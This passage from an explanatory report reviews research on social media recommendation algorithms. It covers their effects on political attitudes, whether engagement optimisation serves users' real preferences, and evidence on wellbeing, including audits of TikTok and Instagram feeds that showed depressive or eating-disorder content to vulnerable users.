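On the second part of the claim, these experiments support a different mechanism from Pariser's. Everyone in the two browser-extension studies kept a personalised feed, and changing the tone and substance of the posts slightly altered their feelings. The posts that X's algorithm added were more conservative for both Democrats and Republicans. What people see can affect their political views, but there is little evidence that the effect comes from seeing a narrower selection than other people do, except perhaps among moderates.

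### Why turning X's algorithm off did not reverse its effects

Turning on X's algorithmic feed made people more conservative, but turning it off didn't make them less so. The table shows the effect of each switch in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their existing feed.

| | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
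| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off are. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significant effects from turning it off, because about three times as many people had started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one.

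Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Someone who turns the algorithm on might enjoy posts by a conservative activist and follow that account. If they later return to the chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, they will still see the activist's posts.

To check this, the researchers looked at the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm. If these people had switched back, the share of posts by conservative accounts in their feeds would have been 9 percentage points higher than in the group that never switched, a relative increase of 60%. The researchers found no such difference before the experiment.

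The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that attitudes changed. Only some participants shared which accounts they followed. Among those who did and had started on the chronological feed, just over 30 people who switched feeds followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with just over 20 who did not switch. This difference of about ten people could shrink considerably if the study were repeated.

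People had also chosen their original feed. Those on the chronological feed were older and better educated on average, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for personality. People who choose to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from people who accept the default.

No one measured the views of long-standing users before they first saw the algorithmic feed. The feed may have made them more conservative years earlier, with the effect lasting after the algorithm was turned off, or it may never have affected them much. Turning the algorithm off would have produced the same result either way. A better test would be to turn it on for people who had never used it, then turn it off again, and survey them throughout.

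### Why Facebook and X gave different answers

The results of the two experiments are more alike than their headlines suggest. Affective polarisation didn't change in either experiment, and turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes in either. The new finding on X came from turning the algorithm on, which the Meta researchers did not test. It concerned opinions about events in the news, and such opinions may change more easily than loyalty to a party.

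The services also differed in how much politics users saw. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. On Facebook, posts linking to political news made up 3.9% of what American adults saw during the 2020 study, according to Iyer. Although that category is narrower, Facebook users clearly saw less politics, so reordering their feeds had less scope to influence them. X's algorithm also showed far fewer posts by news organisations than the chronological feed did, 11% against 27%, and more by political activists.

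The timing of the 2020 experiment may also have affected its results. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's feed during the experiment to limit false claims about voter fraud. In a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the study. Guess and colleagues had reported that the usual feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Part of that difference probably came from the emergency changes, though Bagchi and colleagues note that the two figures use different definitions and that the dates don't match exactly.

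The comparison group in the Meta study therefore used an unusually cautious version of the algorithm for part of the time. Facebook's ordinary ranking might have compared less favourably with a chronological feed. This does not mean the ordinary ranking would have affected polarisation, but it limits what we can conclude from the study about Facebook in other years.

The results from X may not apply elsewhere either. The experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Donald Trump, and X has changed its ranking several times since. In heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine*, communication researcher Judith Möller says that only 5% of people in Germany use X for news, and that researchers would first have to check whether the feed there favours conservative views.

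### Do the changes last?

None of the experiments on X that changed people's views measured those views again weeks after the feed had returned to normal. Gauthier and colleagues surveyed participants while they were still on their assigned feed. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed participants one day after the experiment. They also found that extra hostile posts made people angrier and sadder in the moment, but this effect no longer showed in the final survey. Stray and colleagues measured a small reduction in hostility after months of altered feeds, which suggests that the effect didn't wear off as people got used to the new ranking. It could still have disappeared once participants removed the extension.

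Short experiments can also miss effects that build up slowly. An effect too small to detect in seven weeks might matter after ten years, or people might get used to it and stop responding, so scaling up a seven-week result to a decade would be a guess.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed moved 1% of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would shift by 0.01 SD. The Meta study could not have detected a shift that small, yet on a service with 200 million users it would mean two million people with markedly different views. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, interest in politics or use of YouTube, but they acknowledge that they could have missed a small, susceptible group. They also had trouble recruiting enough people willing to spend that long on a study, so a much larger study may not be practical.

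Finally, when an experiment changes the feeds of only a few thousand people, politicians, journalists and activists keep writing for the ranking that most users have. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that readers felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after seeing posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking than after seeing posts from a chronological feed. If such posts reach more people, writers have a reason to produce more of them, and these would appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing the two feeds would miss that effect because it reaches both groups.

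The best evidence on the third part of the claim concerns what people see rather than what they think. The experiment on X suggests that an algorithm can lead people to follow accounts within weeks, which has a lasting effect on their feeds. It is not known whether the opinions last as long as the follows.

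## Does optimising for engagement give people what they want?

People who spend an hour on a feed usually want at least some of what they find there, but they may wish they had stopped after ten minutes. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which people show through their choices, and stated preferences, which they report when asked. Engagement optimisation relies on revealed preferences, so it works well for users when their clicks and viewing time match what they would choose on reflection.

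### The case for engagement

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that engagement data are easy to collect and that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data. A service with millions of videos needs evidence about nearly all of them, including new ones, and could never ask users enough questions to get it. Behaviour also requires people to give something up, so someone who spends two hours finishing a film has arguably given better evidence of liking it than someone who ticks a box to say it sounds interesting.

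Personalised rankings, which depend heavily on such data, can leave people better off. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, describe a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings substantially increased consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, compared with showing everyone the best sellers. Some people gained much more than others. Economists usually infer consumer surplus from people's choices, so it may miss choices that people regret.

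### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Suppose a company can offer a person one of two feeds. On feed A, the person continues after each item with probability 0.9 and loses 0.1 units of value per item, because they would rather be doing something else. On feed B, they continue with probability 0.7 and gain 0.2 units per item. The expected number of items viewed is 1 divided by the probability of stopping after each item.

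| | Chance of going on | Value per item | Expected items | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10 | −1.0 |
| Feed B | 0.7 | +0.2 | 3.3 | +0.67 |

A company that maximises engagement would choose feed A, which leaves the person worse off than if they had not opened it. But long sessions can be good for people. If each item on feed A were worth 0.2 units, a visit would be worth 2.0 units, and the company would have chosen the better feed.

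Kleinberg and colleagues modelled why people keep consuming something when they would rather stop. They compare it to eating potato chips at a party. A guest may empty the bowl while hoping somebody will move it out of reach, and a host who takes the empty bowl as a sign that the guest wants more will make things worse.

The model divides a person into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the decision passes to system 2, which is reflective and considers whether carrying on is worth the time. Four numbers describe a visit:

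- v is the average value of an item while the person is still interested.
- W is the value they would get from spending the same time on something else.
- q is the chance, after each item, that they are still interested.
- p is the chance that an item draws them on to the next one on impulse, which the researchers call moreishness.

Expected items = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Expected value = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

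The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the person wants. The second covers the items they see after they have had enough, each of which costs them W. For example, if v is 3 and W is 1, the formulas give these results:

| | p | q | Expected items | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.50 | 3 | 3 |
| Much more moreish | 0.8 | 0.50 | 6 | 0 |
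| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 0.83 | 6 | 12 |

People view six items per visit in both of the last two versions of the feed, but a visit is worth nothing in one and 12 in the other. A company that looks only at session length can't tell them apart. If it raised moreishness above 0.8, a visit would be worth less than nothing and people would stop coming. Engagement would climb steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to an addict going "cold turkey".

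Their main result is that if the most engaging content is not the best content for the user, it must be more moreish, or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less value per item. A long series of instructional videos could do the latter if one short video would have taught people the same thing. Maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Making a feed more moreish can also benefit people up to a point, because a thriller that is hard to switch off may be more enjoyable too.

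The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but goes wrong because it assumes that people want whatever they keep watching. Real companies also have a financial reason to favour long sessions, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) notes that social media companies earn most of their revenue from advertising.

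### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* audited Twitter (now X) in February 2023 to compare users' revealed and stated preferences. The researchers recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based feed would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then viewed all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

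Participants rated tweets from the engagement-based feed only 0.06 standard deviations (SD) higher than those from the chronological feed. They rated political tweets from the engagement-based feed 0.18 SD lower than those from the chronological feed. The chronological feed is a weak baseline because it doesn't select posts for quality. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based feed.

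Anger may explain some of the difference. Tweets in the engagement-based feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 SD overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They also made readers angrier, by 0.27 SD. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that companies test which feeds bring people back and that a pleasant feed would do so. Readers also felt slightly happier (0.12 SD), so the algorithm seems to have favoured tweets that provoked any kind of reaction.

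The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, giving 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement-based feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. People mainly wanted less hostility toward their own side. A variant that favoured the less hostile of equally rated tweets greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

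This part of the study was exploratory, and a real service could choose from thousands of posts instead of 20. Twitter's algorithm had already picked half of the tweets in the simulation, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### How much use comes from poor self-control?

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, estimated how much more people use their phones than they would choose to in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and participants usually couldn't override a limit immediately, so they had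 to decide in advance how much to use each app.

Limits were optional, but 78% of these participants set limits that restricted their use and kept them through the final weeks. Their time on the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who already used their phones exactly as much as they wanted would have little reason to pay for the tool.

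The researchers also found that use is habit-forming. They offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day. Between three and six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. If using an app today makes someone use it more tomorrow, a lapse of self-control also increases later use. Allowing for this, Allcott and colleagues calculate that poor self-control accounts for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use.

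The 22-minute reduction was measured, while the 31% comes from a model that depends on assumptions such as how quickly habits fade. The 31% is also an overall figure, and participants varied widely. Poor self-control accounted for less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people foresee whether a visit will leave them worse off and stay away if it will, so nobody would open feed A. Participants in this experiment underestimated their future use by about 4%. This small error suggests that someone could keep opening a feed like A because they expect to stop sooner than they do.

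The experiment doesn't show how much of the unwanted use personalisation caused. People can lose track of time in a web browser that has no recommender, or return to an app because a friend messaged them. The participants had also volunteered for the study, which took place early in the pandemic and before short videos became so popular. When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population more closely, the estimated effect of poor self-control increased.

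Someone can want to use an app a third less and still value it highly, so overuse doesn't mean they would be better off without it. In *Digital addiction*, a policy paper based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate the loss from poor self-control at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20.3 billion a year across American social media users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion in consumer surplus each year. These figures are rough, and the effects on mental health need separate evidence.

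### Clicks without interest

Some unwanted engagement lasts only seconds. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied "tolerance", their term for when someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises it doesn't interest them and stays with it for a while anyway. A recommender that learns from clicks would count this as a success.

In one survey by Zou and colleagues, with 2,879 valid responses, 59% of people said they felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt they had wasted their time, after spending a while on a recommendation that turned out not to interest them. 70% said they would eventually stop using the platform if this kept happening. The researchers recruited mainly through a website for Chinese software developers. Their questions also described an annoying experience and then asked whether it would put people off, which makes it easy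 to say yes.

The researchers then ran experiments on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had treated every click as a sign of interest. The researchers identified clicks where the person went on to watch a smaller share of the video than they usually did. In two tests, they trained the model to treat these clicks as rejections, and in two others as weak signs of interest. Each test lasted a week, with 80,000 people using the changed version.

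| How the model treated these clicks | Users returning the next day | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| As rejections, test 1 | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| As rejections, test 2 | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| As weak interest, test 1 | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| As weak interest, test 2 | +0.58% | −1.77% |

More people came back the next day in all four tests, and in three of them people spent less time on the service. The paper gives no margins of error, and the daily changes in return visits ranged from −1.82% to +2.70%. But return visits rose on 21 of the 28 days, which would be unlikely if the change being tested had no effect.

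Zou and colleagues suggest that sessions became shorter because people wasted less time. This is plausible, but they didn't ask users whether they were more satisfied, and they acknowledge that people may return to a service out of habit. Watching less of a video than usual is also an imperfect sign of tolerance, since someone may get the recipe they wanted in the first thirty seconds. Return visits are a form of engagement too, so the tests show that a company can gain on one measure of engagement while losing on another, but not which measure is closer to what people want.

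### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook tried to improve its feed by rewarding a different kind of engagement. Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that it would prioritise posts that spark conversations and meaningful interactions between people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that connecting with people was associated with happiness and health, while passively watching videos might not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

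Facebook also had business reasons for the change. According to WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018), Zuckerberg said that time spent interacting with people was more profitable than time spent passively watching video. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

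Facebook measured the success of the new ranking with a points system. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. The company adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Hagey and Horwitz don't mention any adjustment for whether the exchange was friendly.

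In company tests that August, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Comments declined more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by Facebook's data scientists that summer, many users felt that the quality of their feeds had declined.

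Critics inside and outside Facebook argued that the new ranking rewarded outrage. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained that Facebook was favouring the publisher's most divisive material. One BuzzFeed post about white people drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising it or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Facebook's researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

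Facebook disputed the wider conclusion. Its spokesman Andy Stone said some partisan divisions had been growing since long before the platform existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that a Facebook team worked to limit this. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that the company still described the goal as improving people's experience.

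Some of the critics had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own choice to attack its rivals. Hagey and Horwitz report no evidence that isolates how much anger the change added. The user surveys are harder to dismiss, because Facebook ran them itself and asked users about the experience that the change was meant to improve.

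The company was also reluctant to give up the engagement it had gained. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it materially reduced the new measure of interaction. Facebook had already removed the boost for civic and health posts. In 2021, it began tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

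### Are stated preferences any better?

What people say they want can also be misleading. They may overstate tastes they consider virtuous, to impress whoever is asking or because they are describing the person they hope to become. Someone might ask for documentaries about climate policy and then spend every evening watching baking contests. A service that based its recommendations on that request would suggest films they don't watch. Their viewing could reflect a failure of self-control, or they might need to relax after work and benefit more from the baking contests.

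People's stated preferences can also be partisan. The Twitter users who wanted fewer attacks on their own side, but not on the other, may have been sincere. In that case, a feed that followed their wishes would give them what they want and still be bad for political debate. Survey answers also depend on respondents' memory and patience. The audit asked people several questions about each of roughly 20 tweets, and the researchers couldn't rule out that fatigue affected the answers.

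Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective system's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which is a judgement about which preferences should count and can't be proved with the model. People who plan on Sunday to read serious news all week may have forgotten how tired they will be by Tuesday. Ashton and Franklin's idea of meta-preferences has the same problem, because a wish to have better tastes may not be a good guide to what someone will enjoy tonight.

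The time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment are stronger evidence than a survey answer because participants who set a limit lost access to the app when the time ran out. The researchers had encouraged participants to match their limits to the screen time they considered ideal, which probably made the effect larger than it would be if an app merely offered the tool. But participants kept the limits for weeks, and other measures also tended to show a desire to cut down among those who used the limits most. This suggests that they weren't setting limits just to please the researchers.

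Surveys can help a company check whether engagement reflects what users value, even if the answers are biased. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how satisfied they are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. This pattern would still appear if people exaggerated their satisfaction by the same amount every time. The answers would mislead the company only if the bias changed with session length, as it might if people were embarrassed to admit that they had enjoyed four hours of videos.

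## Do personalised feeds harm wellbeing?

Someone worried about TikTok's effect on them can delete it, switch off personalisation, or keep the personalised feed and try to see fewer sad videos. Studies of these options have found small benefits from leaving some apps and no clear change in mental health from switching personalisation off. They have also found that feeds can fill up with distressing videos when someone lingers on similar ones.

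### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

In the largest experiment on leaving social media, people who gave up Facebook or Instagram felt slightly better. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the service. The researchers offered a random 27% $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the November 2020 election. They offered the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week, so the experiment measures the effect of the other five. Afterwards, everyone reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index.

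| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on the app | −37 minutes | −20 minutes |
| Daily time on all phone apps | −9 minutes | no significant change |
| Improvement in emotional state | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Where the improvement would move someone at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |

On average, this is equivalent to about four in every hundred people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The margin of error for Facebook runs from about 0.03 to 0.09 SD, so the benefit is probably real but small. The Instagram result is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for testing 61 outcomes, most of them political. The American magazine Reason (2025) made this point in response to a post on X that had publicised both results. The result was significant before the adjustment, which may be too strict for someone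 interested only in wellbeing.

About a quarter of the participants let researchers track their phones. Among them, those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and other apps, several of which also have personalised feeds. It doesn't show what would happen if people spent the time with friends or asleep.

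In seven earlier experiments, people stayed off social media for at least a week. The combined results suggest a larger benefit of 0.11 SD, but most of the experiments were small, and their results ranged from 0.02 SD among 151 people to 0.47 SD among 140. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by 0.27 SD on average. Cutting down may also help a little. The Hamilton Project, an American policy group, reports that people who reduced their use in the phone-limits experiment lost less sleep to their phones and felt modestly better overall.

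Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited to the deactivation experiment completed it, and they may have been unusually ready for a break. The timing could also matter, since mood in the control groups fell by 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations around the election. But deactivation did not help politically active people significantly more than others, so there is no sign that election news explains the benefit. Several of the researchers worked at Meta, though the independent academics had final authority over the analysis and the text.

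The benefit of leaving Facebook may come from something other than losing its ranked feed. A study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, which Allcott and colleagues describe, suggests that a social network can do harm without one. Facebook reached different American colleges at different times in 2004 and 2005, when it had no news feed. Using these differences in timing, the study found that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations when the site arrived.

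### Switching personalisation off

*A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022) tested both leaving Douyin, China's TikTok, and removing its personalisation. The plan was to have three groups of about 75 people each for four weeks from the end of May 2022. One group used Douyin as usual, another logged out so that the app would stop personalising what they saw, and the third stopped using it.

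The people who logged out went on to use Douyin less, as an earlier section described. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* adds that they reported working or studying more efficiently and viewed the app more negatively. The people who stopped using Douyin reported worse mental health than the control group, and after the four weeks they went back to using it about as much as everyone else.

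The published summary gives no effect sizes, so these results are hard to weigh. With 75 people in each group, a difference would need to be about 0.3 SD, five times the Facebook effect, to reach statistical significance in a simple comparison. So either leaving Douyin made people feel a good deal worse, or chance exaggerated the result. The summary mentions no change in mental health among people who logged out, but a study of this size would probably have missed a modest one. The team registered the trial four weeks after the intervention ended, with outcomes ranging from mental health to creativity and reading ability, so the registration can't show which results they had expected.

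Several differences could explain why people felt worse without Douyin and better without Facebook. Douyin is mainly entertainment, so people who stopped using it may have lost something they enjoyed. China still had strict Covid controls in mid-2022, when people may have valued entertainment on their phones more than usual. The Facebook survey also covered only the last four of the six weeks, so it missed the first days, when giving up an app may be hardest.

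Logging out probably changes more than personalisation, since logged-out users can't easily follow favourite accounts or keep up with friends. The gain in efficiency could also have come from spending less time on the app.

The researchers have since run a larger version. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) describes a trial with 750 planned participants from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025. According to the analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), participants rated their loneliness, happiness, stress, anxiety, concentration and sleep every week. They also uploaded screenshots of their screen time, and a program checked eight times a day whether people in the two treatment groups had logged in. With 250 people per group, the trial should reliably detect effects of about 0.25 SD. The registry entry lists no results.

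*What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) reports a two-week experiment with 612 TikTok users in the European Union. Turning personalisation off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health. SIPS (2025), a psychology conference, listed what appears to be the same experiment while it was under way and described a control group that used TikTok as normal.

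The experiment found no measurable effect, but there could still be a small one. If the two groups were equal in size, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.23 SD or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as small as that of leaving Facebook. Two weeks may also be too short for mental health to change much. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that personalisation alone makes the average user much more depressed or anxious within two weeks.

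In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 people used TikTok as usual for a week and then spent a week with a less personalised feed. In the second week, they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and reported better self-regulation. They also enjoyed it less, which plausibly explains why they used it less. The study had no separate control group, so some of the change could have come from filling in a daily survey or from the novelty of the new feed wearing off.

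Turning personalisation off may therefore give people some control over their time but take away some pleasure. An overall wellbeing score could stay the same while both change. The Twitter audit found a similar mix in people's reactions to individual posts, with more anger but also slightly more happiness.

### What can a feed show someone who is unhappy?

Averages across all users may not apply to someone who is already depressed, so researchers have also audited feeds with test accounts that imitate a depressed user's behaviour.

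In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely" and half for phrases such as "depression help". Software then scrolled through 40 recommended videos a day on each account. On some accounts, it spent an extra 25 seconds on every video about mental health and skipped the rest. On others, it skipped the mental health videos and spent the extra time on the rest. On the remaining accounts, it watched every video for about seven seconds.

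Mental-health videos came to fill about 45% of the feed when the software lingered on them, 16–20% when it treated all videos alike, and 11–13% when it skipped them. The account's first searches made little difference to these shares.

The search did affect the kind of mental-health videos that accounts received. These videos include professional advice as well as material that could make someone feel worse. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help got more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, and those that had expressed distress got the opposite. Both groups received videos in the suicide and self-harm category. The most common potentially harmful videos promoted relentless positivity or encouraged people to diagnose themselves. A language model classified the videos, and its labels for harmful ones matched a human's only moderately well.

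Jamie and colleagues conclude that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed, even if the user then avoids the topic. This is possible, but every account in the study had made such a search, so the results cannot show how much of the remaining 11–20% a new user would have seen anyway.

A larger audit, *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026), collected 36,971 videos with accounts registered as 13, 16, 19 and 40 years old in France, Italy and Sweden. When the accounts searched for harmful keywords, 35–56% of the results were harmful, but the share of harmful videos in the feed soon returned to its earlier level. The software scrolled past each video within about a second, which gave TikTok little sign of interest. Together, the two audits suggest that watch time affects the feed more than searches do.

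Even without a search, 23% to 49% of the videos in this audit counted as harmful, depending on the country and the account holder's age. In France, the figure was about the same for a 13-year-old's account as for a 40-year-old's. These shares are high partly because the definition of harm is broad, with 13 categories that include gambling, alcohol and sexually suggestive content, which was the most common. A language model labelled the videos, and its labels matched those of native speakers only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

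For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher set up three TikTok accounts in France registered as 13-year-olds, watched every post about sadness or mental health twice, and skipped everything else. Depressive content became common in the feeds after less than an hour of scrolling. Within three to four hours, the accounts received videos that romanticised suicide or showed young people saying they intended to end their lives. Amnesty had asked TikTok what it had changed since a similar report in 2023, and the company listed wellbeing measures, most of which Amnesty says were already in place. Months later, Amnesty shared its main findings with TikTok before publication and got no reply.

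*Dangerous by Design*, an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project with the campaign group Reset, found that Instagram recommended accounts promoting anorexia and bulimia to users who showed an interest in getting thin.

### How often do real users see it?

An audit shows what a service can recommend to someone who behaves in a particular way. It doesn't measure how many people behave that way, so it can't show how often users receive such recommendations. Amnesty's test accounts watched every sad video twice and nothing else for hours, whereas an unhappy teenager may also watch football clips, send some to a friend and get bored.

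The median TikTok user watches about 90 videos a day, according to *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025). If mental-health videos made up 45% of that person's feed, they would see about 40 a day. Audits can understate what happens to real people, who like, share and follow as well as watch, and who may keep an account for years.

Researchers can measure exposure directly if users donate their data. In a study reported by the University of Washington (2024), 347 people donated records of 9.2 million TikTok recommendations. TikTok chose a third to a half of their first 1,000 videos by predicting what they would like. The study did not measure how much of the feed was harmful, but researchers could label donated videos the same way they label videos from test accounts.

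Surveys are easier to run, but they rely on what people remember and choose to report. In a poll commissioned by Amnesty of 1,000 people aged 13 to 25 in France, more than half said they often came across disturbing content, such as idealised bodies or posts promoting eating disorders. While 69% had tried to avoid toxic content, only one in five young people said they had succeeded. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a survey by Pruccoli and colleagues of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for children and adolescents, in which 43% said they had received content promoting eating disorders without looking for it. These patients can't represent teenagers in general, but they are among the people such content is most likely to hurt.

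Meta has some of the best data on real teenagers. In October 2025, Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* revealed an internal Meta study that linked what teenagers saw on Instagram to how they felt about their bodies. Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then examined samples of what they had seen over three months, according to the full story in Deccan Chronicle, *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

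For the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of the posts they saw were what Meta called "eating disorder adjacent". These posts prominently displayed certain body parts, judged body types or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. The figure for the other teenagers was 3.3%. If everyone saw the same number of posts, the fifth of the sample who often felt bad about their bodies saw about 43% of this material. Posts in a wider category, which covered risky behaviour, cruelty, suffering and mature themes, made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for the others.

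Most of these posts broke no Instagram rules. Meta's existing screening tools, which looked for rule-breaking, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 it had halved the amount of age-restricted content it shows them.

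The Meta researchers wrote that they could not establish whether the posts made some teenagers feel worse or teenagers who already felt bad looked for such posts. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content, because much of what people see comes from the feed and not from search. But a feed also responds to what people linger on, so teenagers can influence it without searching.

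To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change how much of this content teenagers see, which is hard to justify if they expect the content to do harm. The nearest equivalent is Piccardi and colleagues' experiment with hostile political posts on X. Its effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey.

### The dispute over teenagers

Governments and courts are acting on the view that social media harms young people. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaks EU law, and AARP's *Proposed $18 Billion Meta Settlement Gives Families More Control* describes a proposed two-hour daily limit for under-18s on Instagram and Facebook combined. Researchers remain divided. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2023 that social media is a major cause of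 an epidemic of mental illness among teenage girls, but another psychologist, Candice Odgers, questioned that explanation in *Nature* in 2024.

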